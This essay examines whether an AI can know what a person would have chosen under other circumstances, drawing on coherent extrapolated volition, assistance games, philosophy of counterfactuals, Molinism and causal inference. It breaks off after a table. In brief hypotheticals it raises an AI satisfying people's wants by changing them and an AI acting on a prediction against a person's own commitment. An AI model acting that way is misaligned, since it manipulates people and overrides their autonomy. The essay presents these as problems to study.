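# Can an AI know what a person would have chosen under other circumstances?

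## What does it mean to say what a person would have chosen, and which AI proposals rely on it?

A counterfactual choice claim is a statement of what a particular person would have chosen in circumstances that did not occur. Families make such claims about unconscious relatives, and people make them about friends when they buy presents. Several proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) would have a machine make such claims and act on them, so those proposals are only as good as the machine's grounds for the claims.

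*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what goal to give an AI far more capable than any human, offers a small example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in A and asks for A, but his helper knows that it is in B. Giving Fred box A would be exactly what he asked for, but it would still seem a poor way to help him. Yudkowsky describes the problem in four ways. Fred would be happier if he opened B. If he takes A, he will later wish he had taken B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and named A only because he guessed wrong. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

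That last statement is the counterfactual choice claim, and it has three parts: a person, an antecedent and a choice. The person is Fred as he stands before the boxes. The antecedent, or "if" part, is the difference from the actual case, here that Fred knows where the diamond is. The choice is B over A. Each part leaves some details open. Fred might learn the truth by looking into the boxes or by hearing it from the helper, and a suspicious Fred who trusts his eyes might not trust the helper. He might also have known since yesterday, in which case he would perhaps have taken the diamond already. These details hardly matter here, because Fred would choose B on almost any way of filling them in. They start to matter when the antecedent is something like "had he thought about it for a year".

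### Four distances

Distance is how much the supposed self or circumstances differ from the actual ones. Four cases cover the range of distances that the AI proposals rely on.

1. The same choice offered again. Fred knows no more than before and faces the same two boxes tomorrow. Would he ask for A a second time?
2. An ordinary change of circumstance. The boxes are across town, or opening one costs a day's wages, or his brother is watching.
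3. Corrected information. Fred knows that the diamond is in B and is otherwise the same man.
4. A much-changed self. Fred has had years of education and argument, and perhaps has a better mind and a better character too.

This order is rough, since learning one fact about a spouse can change a person more than moving to another country does. But the much-changed self is a different sort of problem from the rest. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Fred, a hunter-gatherer from an invented people who have never heard of AI, and asks how Fred would want someone to write the code of a superintelligent one. Fred would need new facts, new disciplines, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Even a crash course would take years. Depending on how those years went, he could become any of several different Freds, who would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might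 not recognise any of them.

Some questions about what a person would have chosen are easy at any distance from the person's actual life. Fred has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, but Yudkowsky is surely right that he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. Other questions become hard after only a small change in circumstances. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI and human preferences, attributed this difficulty to people having no settled preferences about situations they have never considered. He took this as an argument for not straying far from ordinary human life.

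A predictor needs more than one correct prediction about Fred to know claims of this kind reliably. Most of its predictions must come true, and they must be based on the individual. If nine people in ten would take B, a predictor that answers "B" for everybody is right 90 per cent of the time without using any information about Fred. The predictor must also be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence should be true. Calibration matters because some choices are partly a matter of chance, and giving the correct probability of such a choice is better knowledge than predicting it with certainty.

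The hardest requirement is to predict correctly in cases unlike those the predictor learned from. A system with a record of a thousand of Fred's purchases has many examples of repeated choices and ordinary changes of circumstance. If it predicts such choices well, that is some evidence that it can predict what he would do if one of his false beliefs were corrected. It is much weaker evidence that it can predict what he would do after fifty years of moral growth, and the record contains no examples of him after such a change.

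### Choosing, wanting and being better off

In the story of the boxes, what Fred would choose, what he wants and what would make him happier all point to B. This makes the example easy but slightly misleading, because the three often point to different options.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference entry that restates Yudkowsky's AI alignment proposal, describes a person who would choose onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. A predictor could know all three choices with certainty and still not know which pizza to bring. The entry suggests several ways to help. One is to see what the person picks when all three toppings are on offer, which is another fact about choice. Another is to measure which topping they would enjoy most, which is a fact about welfare, or at least pleasure. A third is to work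 out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular, which is a claim about a better-informed self. A fourth is to let them pick their own toppings and only make sure that nothing on the pizza is poisonous.

What people would enjoy most can also differ from what they want. Pepperoni might taste best to these people, but if they are vegetarians, they don't want it, and bringing it to them would be unhelpful, according to Arbital.

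Knowing what a person would have chosen does not by itself entitle anyone to act on it. Yudkowsky holds that a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are bad at this kind of prediction and have a strong tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". Better prediction would weaken the first reason but not the second, at least while people decide what the predictor is for.

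### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B while asking for box A. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want after specified improvements in their knowledge, reasoning and character. The essay proposes that a superintelligent AI should first work out the extrapolated volitions of humankind and act where they agree. Yudkowsky gives the definition in one long sentence, which he calls poetic, and then explains each clause.

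"Knew more" covers cases like the diamond example, where someone has a fact wrong. "Thought faster" is for people who have the facts right but a poor plan. For example, someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see, and prefer, a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends "thought faster" to include thinking better.

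The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" adds changes in character to the counterfactual. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts others and somebody has to stop him. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified at the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. In the case of the boxes, the predictor had to change only one belief. Here it has to reduce an emotion and let Fred mature over years. It chooses the emotion by consulting Fred's own ideals, so it would reach a different result for a Fred who wished he were more ruthless.

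The condition "had grown up farther together" means that a claim about what Fred would have chosen includes claims about the people who would have influenced him. Yudkowsky does not want the AI to extrapolate a Fred who made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. He concedes that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, and adds that a single person's volition is no easier to predict.

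Two more clauses concern what to do with the results. The AI should act "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", and so leave options open when the future depends on decisions that people have yet to make. It should also act "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The closing words, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", apply the method to itself, which may end up rewriting or replacing it. The AI has to establish which of his own desires Fred would want it to take into account, and this requires another claim about what he would choose, on a question he has almost certainly never considered.

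The essay does not supply the method, which Yudkowsky calls "the dynamic". Knowledge of Fred's brain goes in, the AI does "something complicated", and a volition comes out. He points out that one could give the same name to a program that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and decodes the waving of its leaves. He comes closest to specifying the method in his answer to a reader, where he says the result should approximate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, had the person sit and think for a year, and looked at their opinions after fifty years of growing up. He wants this to be a question of simple fact, but it is not obviously one as it stands, since he does not specify the order in which the knowledge arrives or what happens during the fifty years. He also grants that, because of quantum chance, "no definite answer may exist even in principle".

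Yudkowsky names three measures of how badly an extrapolation is going. He calls them ad hoc, but they are useful well outside his proposal.

Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. A person might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a predictable 30 per cent chance of wanting one. In the last case, the uncertainty may come from quantum chance, from facts the predictor lacks, or from a calculation too large to carry out. Better evidence would supply the missing facts, and a bigger computer might finish the calculation, but neither would remove the uncertainty that comes from quantum chance.

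Muddle means that a person's wishes contradict each other. For example, if someone gets a banana, they won't want it, but if they don't get one, they will complain indignantly that they wanted one. Fred is also muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be outraged to find box A empty. Even a predictor that foresees every reaction exactly may find no option that Fred would accept.

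Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how firm the steps that led to it were. He calls the actual decision "ground zero". The person would readily agree with a short-distance volition once it was explained, as Fred would with box B. A medium-distance volition, such as Fred's change of heart about Steve, would seem obvious only after long education and argument. A long-distance volition would be completely incomprehensible to the present person. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast that our remote future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we could follow. He would give such a forecast more weight as a veto than as an instruction. His scale is based on what the present person could understand, whereas the four cases above are based on what the antecedent changes, but claims that are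 distant by one measure are usually distant by the other.

Yudkowsky's proposal requires predicting the volition of a population, which he expects to be easier than predicting any one person's. An AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated humanity would agree to some measure while having little idea whether Fred would. That could be enough for providing emergency help that nearly everybody would accept, but not for finding out what Fred would have chosen.

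Arbital's later restatement keeps the same structure. It names three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some gain in self-control. It also warns against making this the goal of a first attempt at a highly capable AI, partly because phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are complicated and value-laden. Writers in 2026 still cite the proposal, mostly to explain why they are aiming at something else. *Position* (2026), a paper on which human standards AI should follow, objects that it "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem", and prefers to start from a few basic requirements, including accuracy and competence, which people can already check against outside facts. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on AI that supports human flourishing, declines to assume that flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint.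 These objections are separate, since an endpoint might exist that no one can compute, or a successful computation might show that there is no single endpoint.

### Assistance games, idealised preferences and a plain instruction

An assistance game is a formal model in which a machine serves a human whose goals it must infer from behaviour. In the original version, from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), the human knows the goal, the robot does not, and both are scored on how well they achieve it. The robot can learn from watching her only if it has a view of what she would have done with other goals. In one example, a person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. If she wants only the best result for herself and makes two paperclips, the robot can conclude that she does not prefer staples, because if she did,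 she would have made two staples. At most one of the goals the robot considers is hers, so nearly all claims about what she would do with each goal are counterfactual. There can be a great many of these claims, since the test environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10^400 possible goals. The "if" part of each claim must also specify whether she is acting as if alone or acting to inform the robot, because *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* by Lazarski and Fisac (2026) shows that the same action can support different conclusions in the two cases.

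The basic game doesn't require an idealised human, since the goal is fixed and the human already knows it. Any idealisation comes from how preferences are defined. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* builds a general programme on assistance games, in which the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate evidence about them is human behaviour. According to the online summary *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, Russell's book *Human Compatible* treats these preferences as being over whole future lives, based on which life a person would pick after watching each as a film from start to finish. Nobody has ever made that choice, and the summary adds that the possible lives are too many and too varied for anyone to take in. The robot therefore has to infer a hypothetical choice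 between whole lives from everyday behaviour.

Idealised-preference accounts depend on claims about a much-changed self. An idealised preference is one that a person would have under stated ideal conditions, such as full information, and philosophers have used the idea to explain what is good for someone or what is right. In Arbital's version, asking what is right means asking what an idealised version of oneself would want after learning all the facts and considering all the arguments, with perfect self-knowledge and self-control. Arbital writes this kind of wanting as "want*" to distinguish it from the everyday kind. These accounts use everyday choices only as evidence about the idealised self. Philosophers dispute whether it is even coherent to suppose that someone has full information.

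Trott's forum post *Alignment* proposes a simpler recent version, which gives a very good language model the goal, stated in ordinary words, of doing what a named person would have wanted it to do, "having considered this carefully for a while". The person is taken as they were before the AI became superintelligent. This is clever because a system told to satisfy what people want now could succeed by changing what they want, but it can't change what someone would have wanted last year. However, it gets harder to say what the person would have wanted as time passes, because the past person would have to judge situations that nobody had imagined at the time.

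One reader replied, fairly, that Trott had reinvented extrapolated volition for a single person. The same reader separated three tasks: stating the goal, building a machine that really pursues it, and making the machine good at finding out what the person would have wanted. Giving the instruction in plain language helps with the first task. Another reader objected, about the second, that a model that has learned only to continue text will produce whatever would probably follow such an instruction on the internet, which might well be fiction about an obedient AI. This objection has less force against models further trained to follow instructions. Neither exchange makes much progress on the third task. Trott expects a smarter system to understand the intended meaning better, and no doubt it will, but it could understand the words "what Fred would have wanted" without knowing what Fred would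 have wanted.

Companies already give their assistants a modest form of the instruction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic intends its model Claude to behave, tells the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and unstated standards the user might not think to mention. It lists the user's autonomy and wellbeing separately, which roughly matches the division between what a person wants, what they are entitled to decide, and what would make them better off. Its rule on dependence relies on a claim about counterfactual choice, since it accepts a user's reliance on Claude if it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". But the document also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, which a deployed assistant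 can do because the user is there to answer.

The table sets the proposals against the four distances.

| Proposal | Same choice again | Ordinary change of circumstance | Corrected information | Much-changed self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | As evidence only | As evidence only | Needed | Needed, for humankind as a whole |
| Assistance games | Needed, to tell slips from goals | Needed, to act on the inferred goal in new situations | Needed only if the model of the human allows for mistaken beliefs | Not needed in the basic game, where goals stay fixed |
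| Idealised-preference accounts | As evidence only | As evidence only | Needed, for all relevant facts | Needed |
| "Do what the person would have wanted" | As evidence only | Needed, and harder as the world changes | Needed | Needed in part: the person has thought carefully for a while |
| Guidance for Claude in Askell and Carlsmith | As evidence only | Needed | Needed often, though Claude can ask | Needed rarely, for what a user would endorse on reflection |

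## Is there a fact about what a person would have chosen?

An AI can find out what Fred would have chosen only if there is a right answer. If someone asks what he had for breakfast yesterday, what he actually ate makes one answer right, even if nobody remembers it. There is no such event for a choice Fred never made, and philosophers have long argued about what else could make an answer right.

### The closest worlds

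The usual theory begins with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Suppose Fred's café runs out of coffee one morning, so he has tea. To decide whether he would have ordered coffee if there had been any, we look at worlds in which the delivery arrived and everything else is as close as possible to how it really was. In those worlds, Fred has the same habits and the same money in his pocket. If he orders coffee there, it is true that he would have ordered it. Worlds in which he gave up coffee last year are too different from the real one to count.

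Adding detail to the antecedent of a counterfactual (its "if" clause) can reverse the answer. Fred would have ordered coffee if there had been any, but not if there had been some at forty dollars a cup, because the second antecedent is true only in possible worlds less like the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) lists this among the features that every theory has to explain. So an AI that knows what Fred would have done in some circumstances can't assume he would have done the same in a more detailed version of them.

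Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed the theory in the late 1960s and early 1970s, disagreed about ties between equally close worlds. Stalnaker held that "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C is true in the single closest world where A is true. Lewis did not assume that there is only one closest world, so he counted the claim as true when some world with both A and C is closer than any world with A but without C.

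An example from the philosopher W. V. Quine shows the difference. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? A world where both are Italian seems no closer to the actual world than one where both are French. Lewis therefore holds that it is false that Bizet would have been Italian, and also false that he would not have been.

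Stalnaker could not say that, because his theory includes conditional excluded middle, the principle that either C would have been the case if A had been, or C would not have been. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, he treated the composers as a case of vagueness. There are several ways to make "closest" precise. Bizet would have been Italian on some and French on others, but on every one he either would or would not have been Italian. The either-or statement is therefore true, although neither half is definitely true.

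Suppose Fred likes espresso and filter coffee equally and orders them equally often. On Lewis's view, the claim that he would have ordered the espresso is false, and on Stalnaker's it is indeterminate. On either view, an AI can't justify bringing him an espresso by saying he would have ordered it.

The disagreement starts to matter when the AI gives a probability. If nobody ever flips a fair coin, most people will say it is 50 per cent likely that it would have landed heads and 50 per cent likely that it would have landed tails. The two claims can't both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is 100 per cent, as Stalnaker's principle implies. If Lewis is right, both claims are false and people should give each a probability of zero. Language also supports Stalnaker, since "no one would decline if they were invited" seems to mean the same as "everyone would not decline if they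 were invited". Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, adds that the principle seems indispensable to the Rubin causal model, which economists use to estimate causes and effects.

Both theories need an account of closeness between possible worlds, and overall resemblance is not an adequate one. Kit Fine pointed this out with the example of Nixon and a button that launches nuclear missiles. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war, even though a world in which the wiring fails is much more like the actual one. Lewis answered by ranking kinds of similarity, so that an exact match with actual history counts for a lot and approximate resemblance for little or nothing.

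In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek imagines a coin that nobody tosses, connected to a machine that would destroy the world if the coin landed tails. A world where it lands heads is far more like the actual world, but that similarity is no reason to think the coin would have landed heads. An AI could easily make the mistake of treating such similarity as evidence about people. For example, it might conclude that Fred would have declined a job abroad just because the job would have drastically changed his life, which makes the worlds in which he declines it more like the actual one.

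### If the choice was a matter of chance

Hájek thinks the problem goes far beyond ties. He argues that most counterfactuals people assert are false, because their outcomes would have been matters of chance. He borrows two stories from Stalnaker. In one, a thief runs off with a coin after it has landed but before anyone has seen it. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails, and one of them is right. In the other, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Hájek says they are both wrong this time, since nothing would have determined which way the coin landed.

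Even if one choice is much more likely than the others, it does not follow that the person would have made it. Suppose Fred has a 90 per cent chance of ordering coffee each morning, independently of other mornings, and the café has none for thirty days. If 90 per cent is enough for "would", then he would have ordered coffee on the first day, on the second, and so on. Together these claims imply that he would have ordered it on all thirty days, but the chance of that was only about 4 per cent. Hájek's version uses a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads and 100 million tosses. The same problem arises for any threshold short of certainty, given enough tosses.

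Hájek's other main argument from chance uses the word "might". If there was some chance that Fred would order tea, then he might have ordered tea, and it seems contradictory to add that he would have ordered coffee. Under quantum mechanics, almost everything has a tiny chance of going wrong, so Hájek concludes that even "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false.

The chance that Fred's particles would have scattered before he reached the counter is far too small to affect any decision, so an AI can ignore it and say "would" without doing harm. But a 10 per cent chance of tea can affect a decision. The argument therefore matters in practice for choices that could easily have gone either way. Such choices exist at all four distances, including the first, where people sometimes answer differently when someone repeats the question.

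### Replies to Hájek

One reply is to keep conditional excluded middle and accept that there is a fact about how each chancy process would have turned out. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that claims about these outcomes are made true by primitive facts, which nothing more basic explains. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that, if the principle holds, what things are actually like does not fix what would have happened, and it accepts this result. Two worlds could then have the same café, the same brain in Fred's head and the same history, even though Fred would have ordered coffee in one and tea in the other.

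This may allow "he would have ordered coffee" to be true, but it hardly helps a predictor. If the fact can differ while everything about Fred stays the same, no study of Fred will reveal it. An AI could learn from him, at most, how likely he would have been to order coffee.

Karen Lewis gives another reply, based on context. She argues that when people say "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally", they have already set aside the possibility that all the air tunnels out of the room. Critics answer that this leaves two options, both hard to accept: either there would be no chance of tunnelling, which contradicts physics, or there would be a chance and yet it is not true that it might happen. Even if Lewis's reply works for the air, it doesn't work for Fred's order, because someone who asks what Fred would have ordered is asking partly about tea and so has not set that possibility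 aside.

Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, draws the weaker conclusion that chance leaves most ordinary counterfactuals unsettled. He compares them with claims about the future. "Fred will order coffee tomorrow" has a chance below 100 per cent tonight, but few people would call it false for that reason. He also argues that two of Hájek's principles, that chance implies "might" and that "might not" excludes "would", lead to absurd results when combined with some modest rules of reasoning. For example, they imply that a coin could not have both some chance of heads and some chance of tails if someone flipped it. He thinks the best solution is to distinguish being true from being settled as true, so that the principles no longer show that chancy claims are false.

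The comparison with the future is persuasive as a point about language, but it has a limit. Kocurek reports Hájek's reply that tomorrow will settle what Fred orders then, but no later moment will settle what he would have ordered last week. Kocurek doubts that this difference makes the claim about last week false. Still, it means that an AI can check its forecasts of Fred against what he does, but not its claims about what he would have chosen.

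### What an AI can still report

Hájek himself suggests retreating to "would probably". Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, gives a definition. "If A were the case, it is p probable that C would be the case" is true when

ch_t(C | A) = p

The left side is the objective chance of C given A at time t, which Hájek calls the fork time. This is shortly before the antecedent, when things could still have gone either way. A plain "would" requires p to be 1. So it can be true that Fred would have had a 90 per cent chance of ordering coffee, but false that he would have ordered it.

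If every chancy "would" claim is false, an AI that makes such claims with 80 per cent confidence can't be calibrated, however good it is at prediction, because none of them will be true. The AI can avoid this problem by putting the probability inside the claim, such as "there would have been an 80 per cent chance that he chose coffee". Followers of Stalnaker, Lewis, Hájek and Kocurek can all accept a claim of that form, so the AI can make it without resolving their disagreement. For the thirty mornings without coffee, it should say that Fred would have had about 27 coffees on average.

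The AI also has to specify which time it means. Fred's chance of ordering coffee might be 90 per cent at seven o'clock and 60 per cent at eight, after he has read an article about caffeine. The choice of time usually makes little difference for small changes of circumstance, but it matters a great deal for a much-changed self. A wiser Fred, for example, could have started becoming wiser this morning, at school or before he could talk.

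### Could even God know?

Theologians asked the same question about God, whose evidence has no limits. Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit, argued in 1588 that God could plan history in detail and still leave people free, in the sense that nothing causes them to choose as they do. On his account, God knows what each possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and uses this knowledge when deciding what to create. Molina called it middle knowledge because it comes between God's knowledge of everything that is possible and God's knowledge of what will actually happen.

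A standard example comes from the Bible, where David is hiding from King Saul in the town of Keilah. He asks God whether Saul will come for him and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither thing happens. If God's answers were true, they were truths about what Saul and the townspeople would have freely chosen if David had stayed.

Alvin Plantinga reached a similar view in *The Nature of Necessity* (1974), while discussing why God might allow evil. He imagines a mayor who has taken a bribe and asks whether the mayor would have taken a smaller one. Plantinga thinks there is an answer, even if no human can discover it. If the answer is yes, God could not have brought about a world in which the mayor is offered the smaller bribe and freely refuses it, because whether he refuses is up to the mayor.

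Robert Adams replied in 1977 that nothing could make such claims true. One example is the claim that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed. Logic does not guarantee it, and nothing would have caused Saul to besiege the town if he was free. Saul's character and intentions support only the claim that he would probably have done it, because a free person can act out of character or change his mind. Philosophers call this the grounding objection. If Adams is right, God lacks middle knowledge only because there are no such truths to know.

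Plantinga answered that he was surer that some of these claims are true than that every truth needs grounds of the kind Adams wanted. He also asked what grounds the truth that a person freely did something yesterday. If the answer is just that they did it, then perhaps the mayor just is such that he would have taken the bribe. This comparison is not very convincing, because yesterday's action was an event and probably left traces, while "he is such that he would have taken it" seems to restate the disputed claim. Hájek's *Contra counterfactism* traces Stefánsson's primitive facts back to the followers of Molina, and rejects them.

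Even if Molina is right that there are facts about what a person would freely have chosen, that does little to help an AI know them. God might know them directly, but a machine has to work from Fred's words, his actions and perhaps his brain. If Fred is free in Molina's sense, all of that evidence together still leaves his choice open. This objection applies to free choices at all four distances, but it matters little when a person's character leaves almost no chance of the alternative, as when Fred knows which box contains the diamond.

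### If choices are determined

Suppose instead that Fred's state and surroundings, together with the laws of nature, fix every choice he makes. Adams's objection then no longer applies, because facts about Fred and the laws can make the claim about what he would have chosen true. If the situation is completely specified, there is exactly one choice Fred would make, and a predictor with enough knowledge and computing power could in principle work it out. Many philosophers think a choice determined in this way could still be free, though not in Molina's sense.

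The "if" part of an ordinary conditional does not describe a situation completely. Hájek quotes Dorothy Edgington, another philosopher of conditionals, who says that even if coin tosses are deterministic, supposing that someone tossed a coin does not imply that it landed heads. One would have to suppose exactly how they tossed it. Similarly, "if there had been coffee" leaves open what the customer ahead of Fred ordered and what was on Fred's mind when he reached the counter. Even the same choice offered again tomorrow leaves such details open. If Fred orders tea under some versions of these details, Hájek counts "he would have ordered coffee" as false, whether or not the world is deterministic.

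It is more useful to ask what share of the ways end with coffee. That share is again a probability, which an AI can treat much like a chance. But someone has to decide how much weight each way gets. Physicists have a standard method of doing this for the molecules in a gas, but there is no comparable method for the ways a person's life might go. An AI can use Fred's past mornings at the café to give rough weights to coffee and tea, but his past gives it little basis for weighting the ways he might develop over fifty years.

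### Antecedents that leave too much open

Some counterfactual questions leave more than small details unspecified. Quine asked what Julius Caesar would have done if he had been in charge during the Korean War. People who have been discussing Caesar's brutality may say he would have used the atom bomb, while those who have been discussing his weapons may say catapults. More facts about Caesar would not settle this, because someone has to decide which of his features to keep. Courts have the same problem when they ask what an unconscious patient would decide if competent.

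It can also be unclear how much of the past to change. Suppose that Fred, who hates debt, had taken out a large loan. Would he have spent the money? If we keep his past as it was, he would probably have paid the loan back because he hates debt. But perhaps he would have borrowed only if he had badly needed the money, and then he would have spent it. Philosophers call the second kind of reasoning backtracking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which both kinds of answer seem reasonable.

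Even logically equivalent wordings can get different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion in which a light is on whenever two switches are in the same position, and both are currently up. People tend to accept that the light would be off if switch A or switch B were down. They are less willing to accept this if A and B were "not both up", probably because that wording brings to mind the case where both are down. An AI asked about Fred in ordinary language has to work out which cases the questioner has in mind.

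The questioner can often make the antecedent specific enough by adding detail, for example that Fred's own doctor had told him the diagnosis in private last week. This works well for ordinary changes of circumstance and for corrected information, but badly when the person would be very different. "If he had grown wiser for fifty years" covers countless different lives, and anyone who described one of them in detail would be asking a narrower question and would have some control over the answer.

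A counterfactual about an idealised self may also have an impossible antecedent. On both Stalnaker's theory and Lewis's, any counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true. If no human being could be fully informed, it is true that a fully informed Fred would choose A and also true that he would choose B. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the theory to avoid this, but they then have to say which impossible world is closest. It would be simpler to use an antecedent that a person could satisfy, such as knowing the facts on a particular list.

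### Options on a par

Even if chance and wording cause no trouble, Fred may have no settled preference for a predictor to discover, because his options may be "on a par". Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, uses this term for two options when neither is better but they are not equally good. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in Cherwell, her examples include the choice between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher.

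*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the usual test for such cases. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better option. If Fred still has no preference after the raise, the careers were not equally good. Wang applies the test to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. Being able to contribute slightly more to the war would not have settled the matter for him. Some philosophers hold that one option in such a case is better and the person doesn't know which, but Wang describes this as a minority view.

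Chang thinks people settle these choices by committing themselves. When Fred commits to philosophy, he gives himself a new reason to be a philosopher. She says a machine cannot do this for him.

Someone could still predict the choice, because Chang's view is about reasons, and a choice that reasons leave open can still have causes. If Fred's temperament makes it 95 per cent likely that he would commit to philosophy, a good predictor can say so. But the prediction would not show that he already preferred philosophy. If an AI enrolled him in a philosophy degree because of this prediction, he would get the degree without the commitment, and so without the reasons that the commitment would have given him. Parity is therefore a bigger problem for inferring what Fred wants, or for acting on his behalf, than for knowing what he would choose.

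An AI could also fail to notice that the options are on a par. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot identify such cases because their designers built them to optimise. A system that scores each option on a single scale can only find one option better or the two equal. Records of Fred's choices might still show whether he is indifferent between two options or they are on a par. A small bonus for one option should decide nearly all his choices if he is indifferent, but change few of them if the options are on a par.

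Parity can arise even when someone offers Fred the same choice again, but it weakens claims about a much-changed self the most. To become that self, Fred would have to make many hard choices about work, friends and beliefs, and each commitment would change his reasons in the next choice. Ten such choices with two options each allow 1,024 different histories, some of which would include experiences whose value he could not judge beforehand. Unless his character strongly favours one option nearly every time, an AI could at best report how likely each of many later Freds would be, and those Freds might choose differently from one another.

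## Can a claim about a choice that was never made be tested?

No one can find out by waiting what Fred would have ordered if the café had run out of coffee that morning. Doctors face the same difficulty when asked whether a patient who took a drug would have recovered without it. Statisticians have worked out quite precisely how far evidence can answer such questions.

A person has one potential outcome under each of two conditions, and the effect on that person is the difference between the two outcomes. Only one condition occurs, so nobody ever observes both. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, if a child takes a new arithmetic course for a year, we can see their test score afterwards, but not the score they would have had after the ordinary course.

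Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that nothing relevant changes between trials. People who flick a light switch think they have seen both outcomes, because they assume the room would have stayed dark if they had left the switch alone. The other is to assign children at random to the new course or the old one and estimate the average effect. Both rely on assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm. Holland also warns that if children differ a lot, even a careful estimate of the average may be irrelevant to any one of them.

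*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) derives the problem from a simpler constraint: a person can go through a given process only once. If an experimenter repeats the trial, the first one may have changed the person, so the second is like a trial on somebody new. Software is easier to study. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) points out that an analyst with a simulator can reset an artificial agent to an earlier state, change one thing and run it again. Without a simulator, the analyst has to rely on knowledge of similar agents. Nobody can reset Fred, so claims about what he would have chosen always depend partly on what other people have done, or what he has done at other times.

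### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Suppose a company has two letters describing the pension plan it offers its workers. Letter A says members keep 95 per cent of their pay, and letter B says they give up 5 per cent. If the wording changes what people choose, the change is called a framing effect.

- Association: among workers who happened to read letter A, how many joined?
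- Intervention: how many would join if the company sent everybody letter A?
- Counterfactual: Fred read letter A and joined. Would he have joined if he had read letter B?

According to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Assumptions can sometimes substitute for missing information, but more data from a lower level cannot.

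Records alone can give the wrong answer at the second level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic that gives one treatment to its oldest patients, none of whom recover, and another treatment to everyone else. With one choice of numbers, 37.5 per cent of patients on the second treatment recover. But if the clinic gave everybody the first treatment, 40 per cent would recover, against 30 per cent if it gave everybody the second. An AI that learns from purchase records can make the same mistake, because people who read different advertisements often differ in other ways.

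A randomised experiment fixes this, but it does not reach the third level. It shows how many people join with each letter, but not whether the same people would join with either letter. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes questions that need only each potential outcome separately, questions that need the two outcomes jointly, and questions that need both outcomes for a particular individual, as claims about Fred do.

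### How much an experiment leaves open

Suppose the company draws lots to decide who gets which letter. Sixty per cent of those who get letter A join, compared with 40 per cent of those who get letter B. The wording matters, but many different workforces would produce these results. The table shows the two extremes.

| What the worker would do | Fewest people affected by the wording | Most people affected by the wording |
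|---|---|---|
| Join with either letter | 40% | 0% |
| Join only with letter A | 20% | 60% |
| Join only with letter B | 0% | 40% |
| Join with neither | 40% | 0% |

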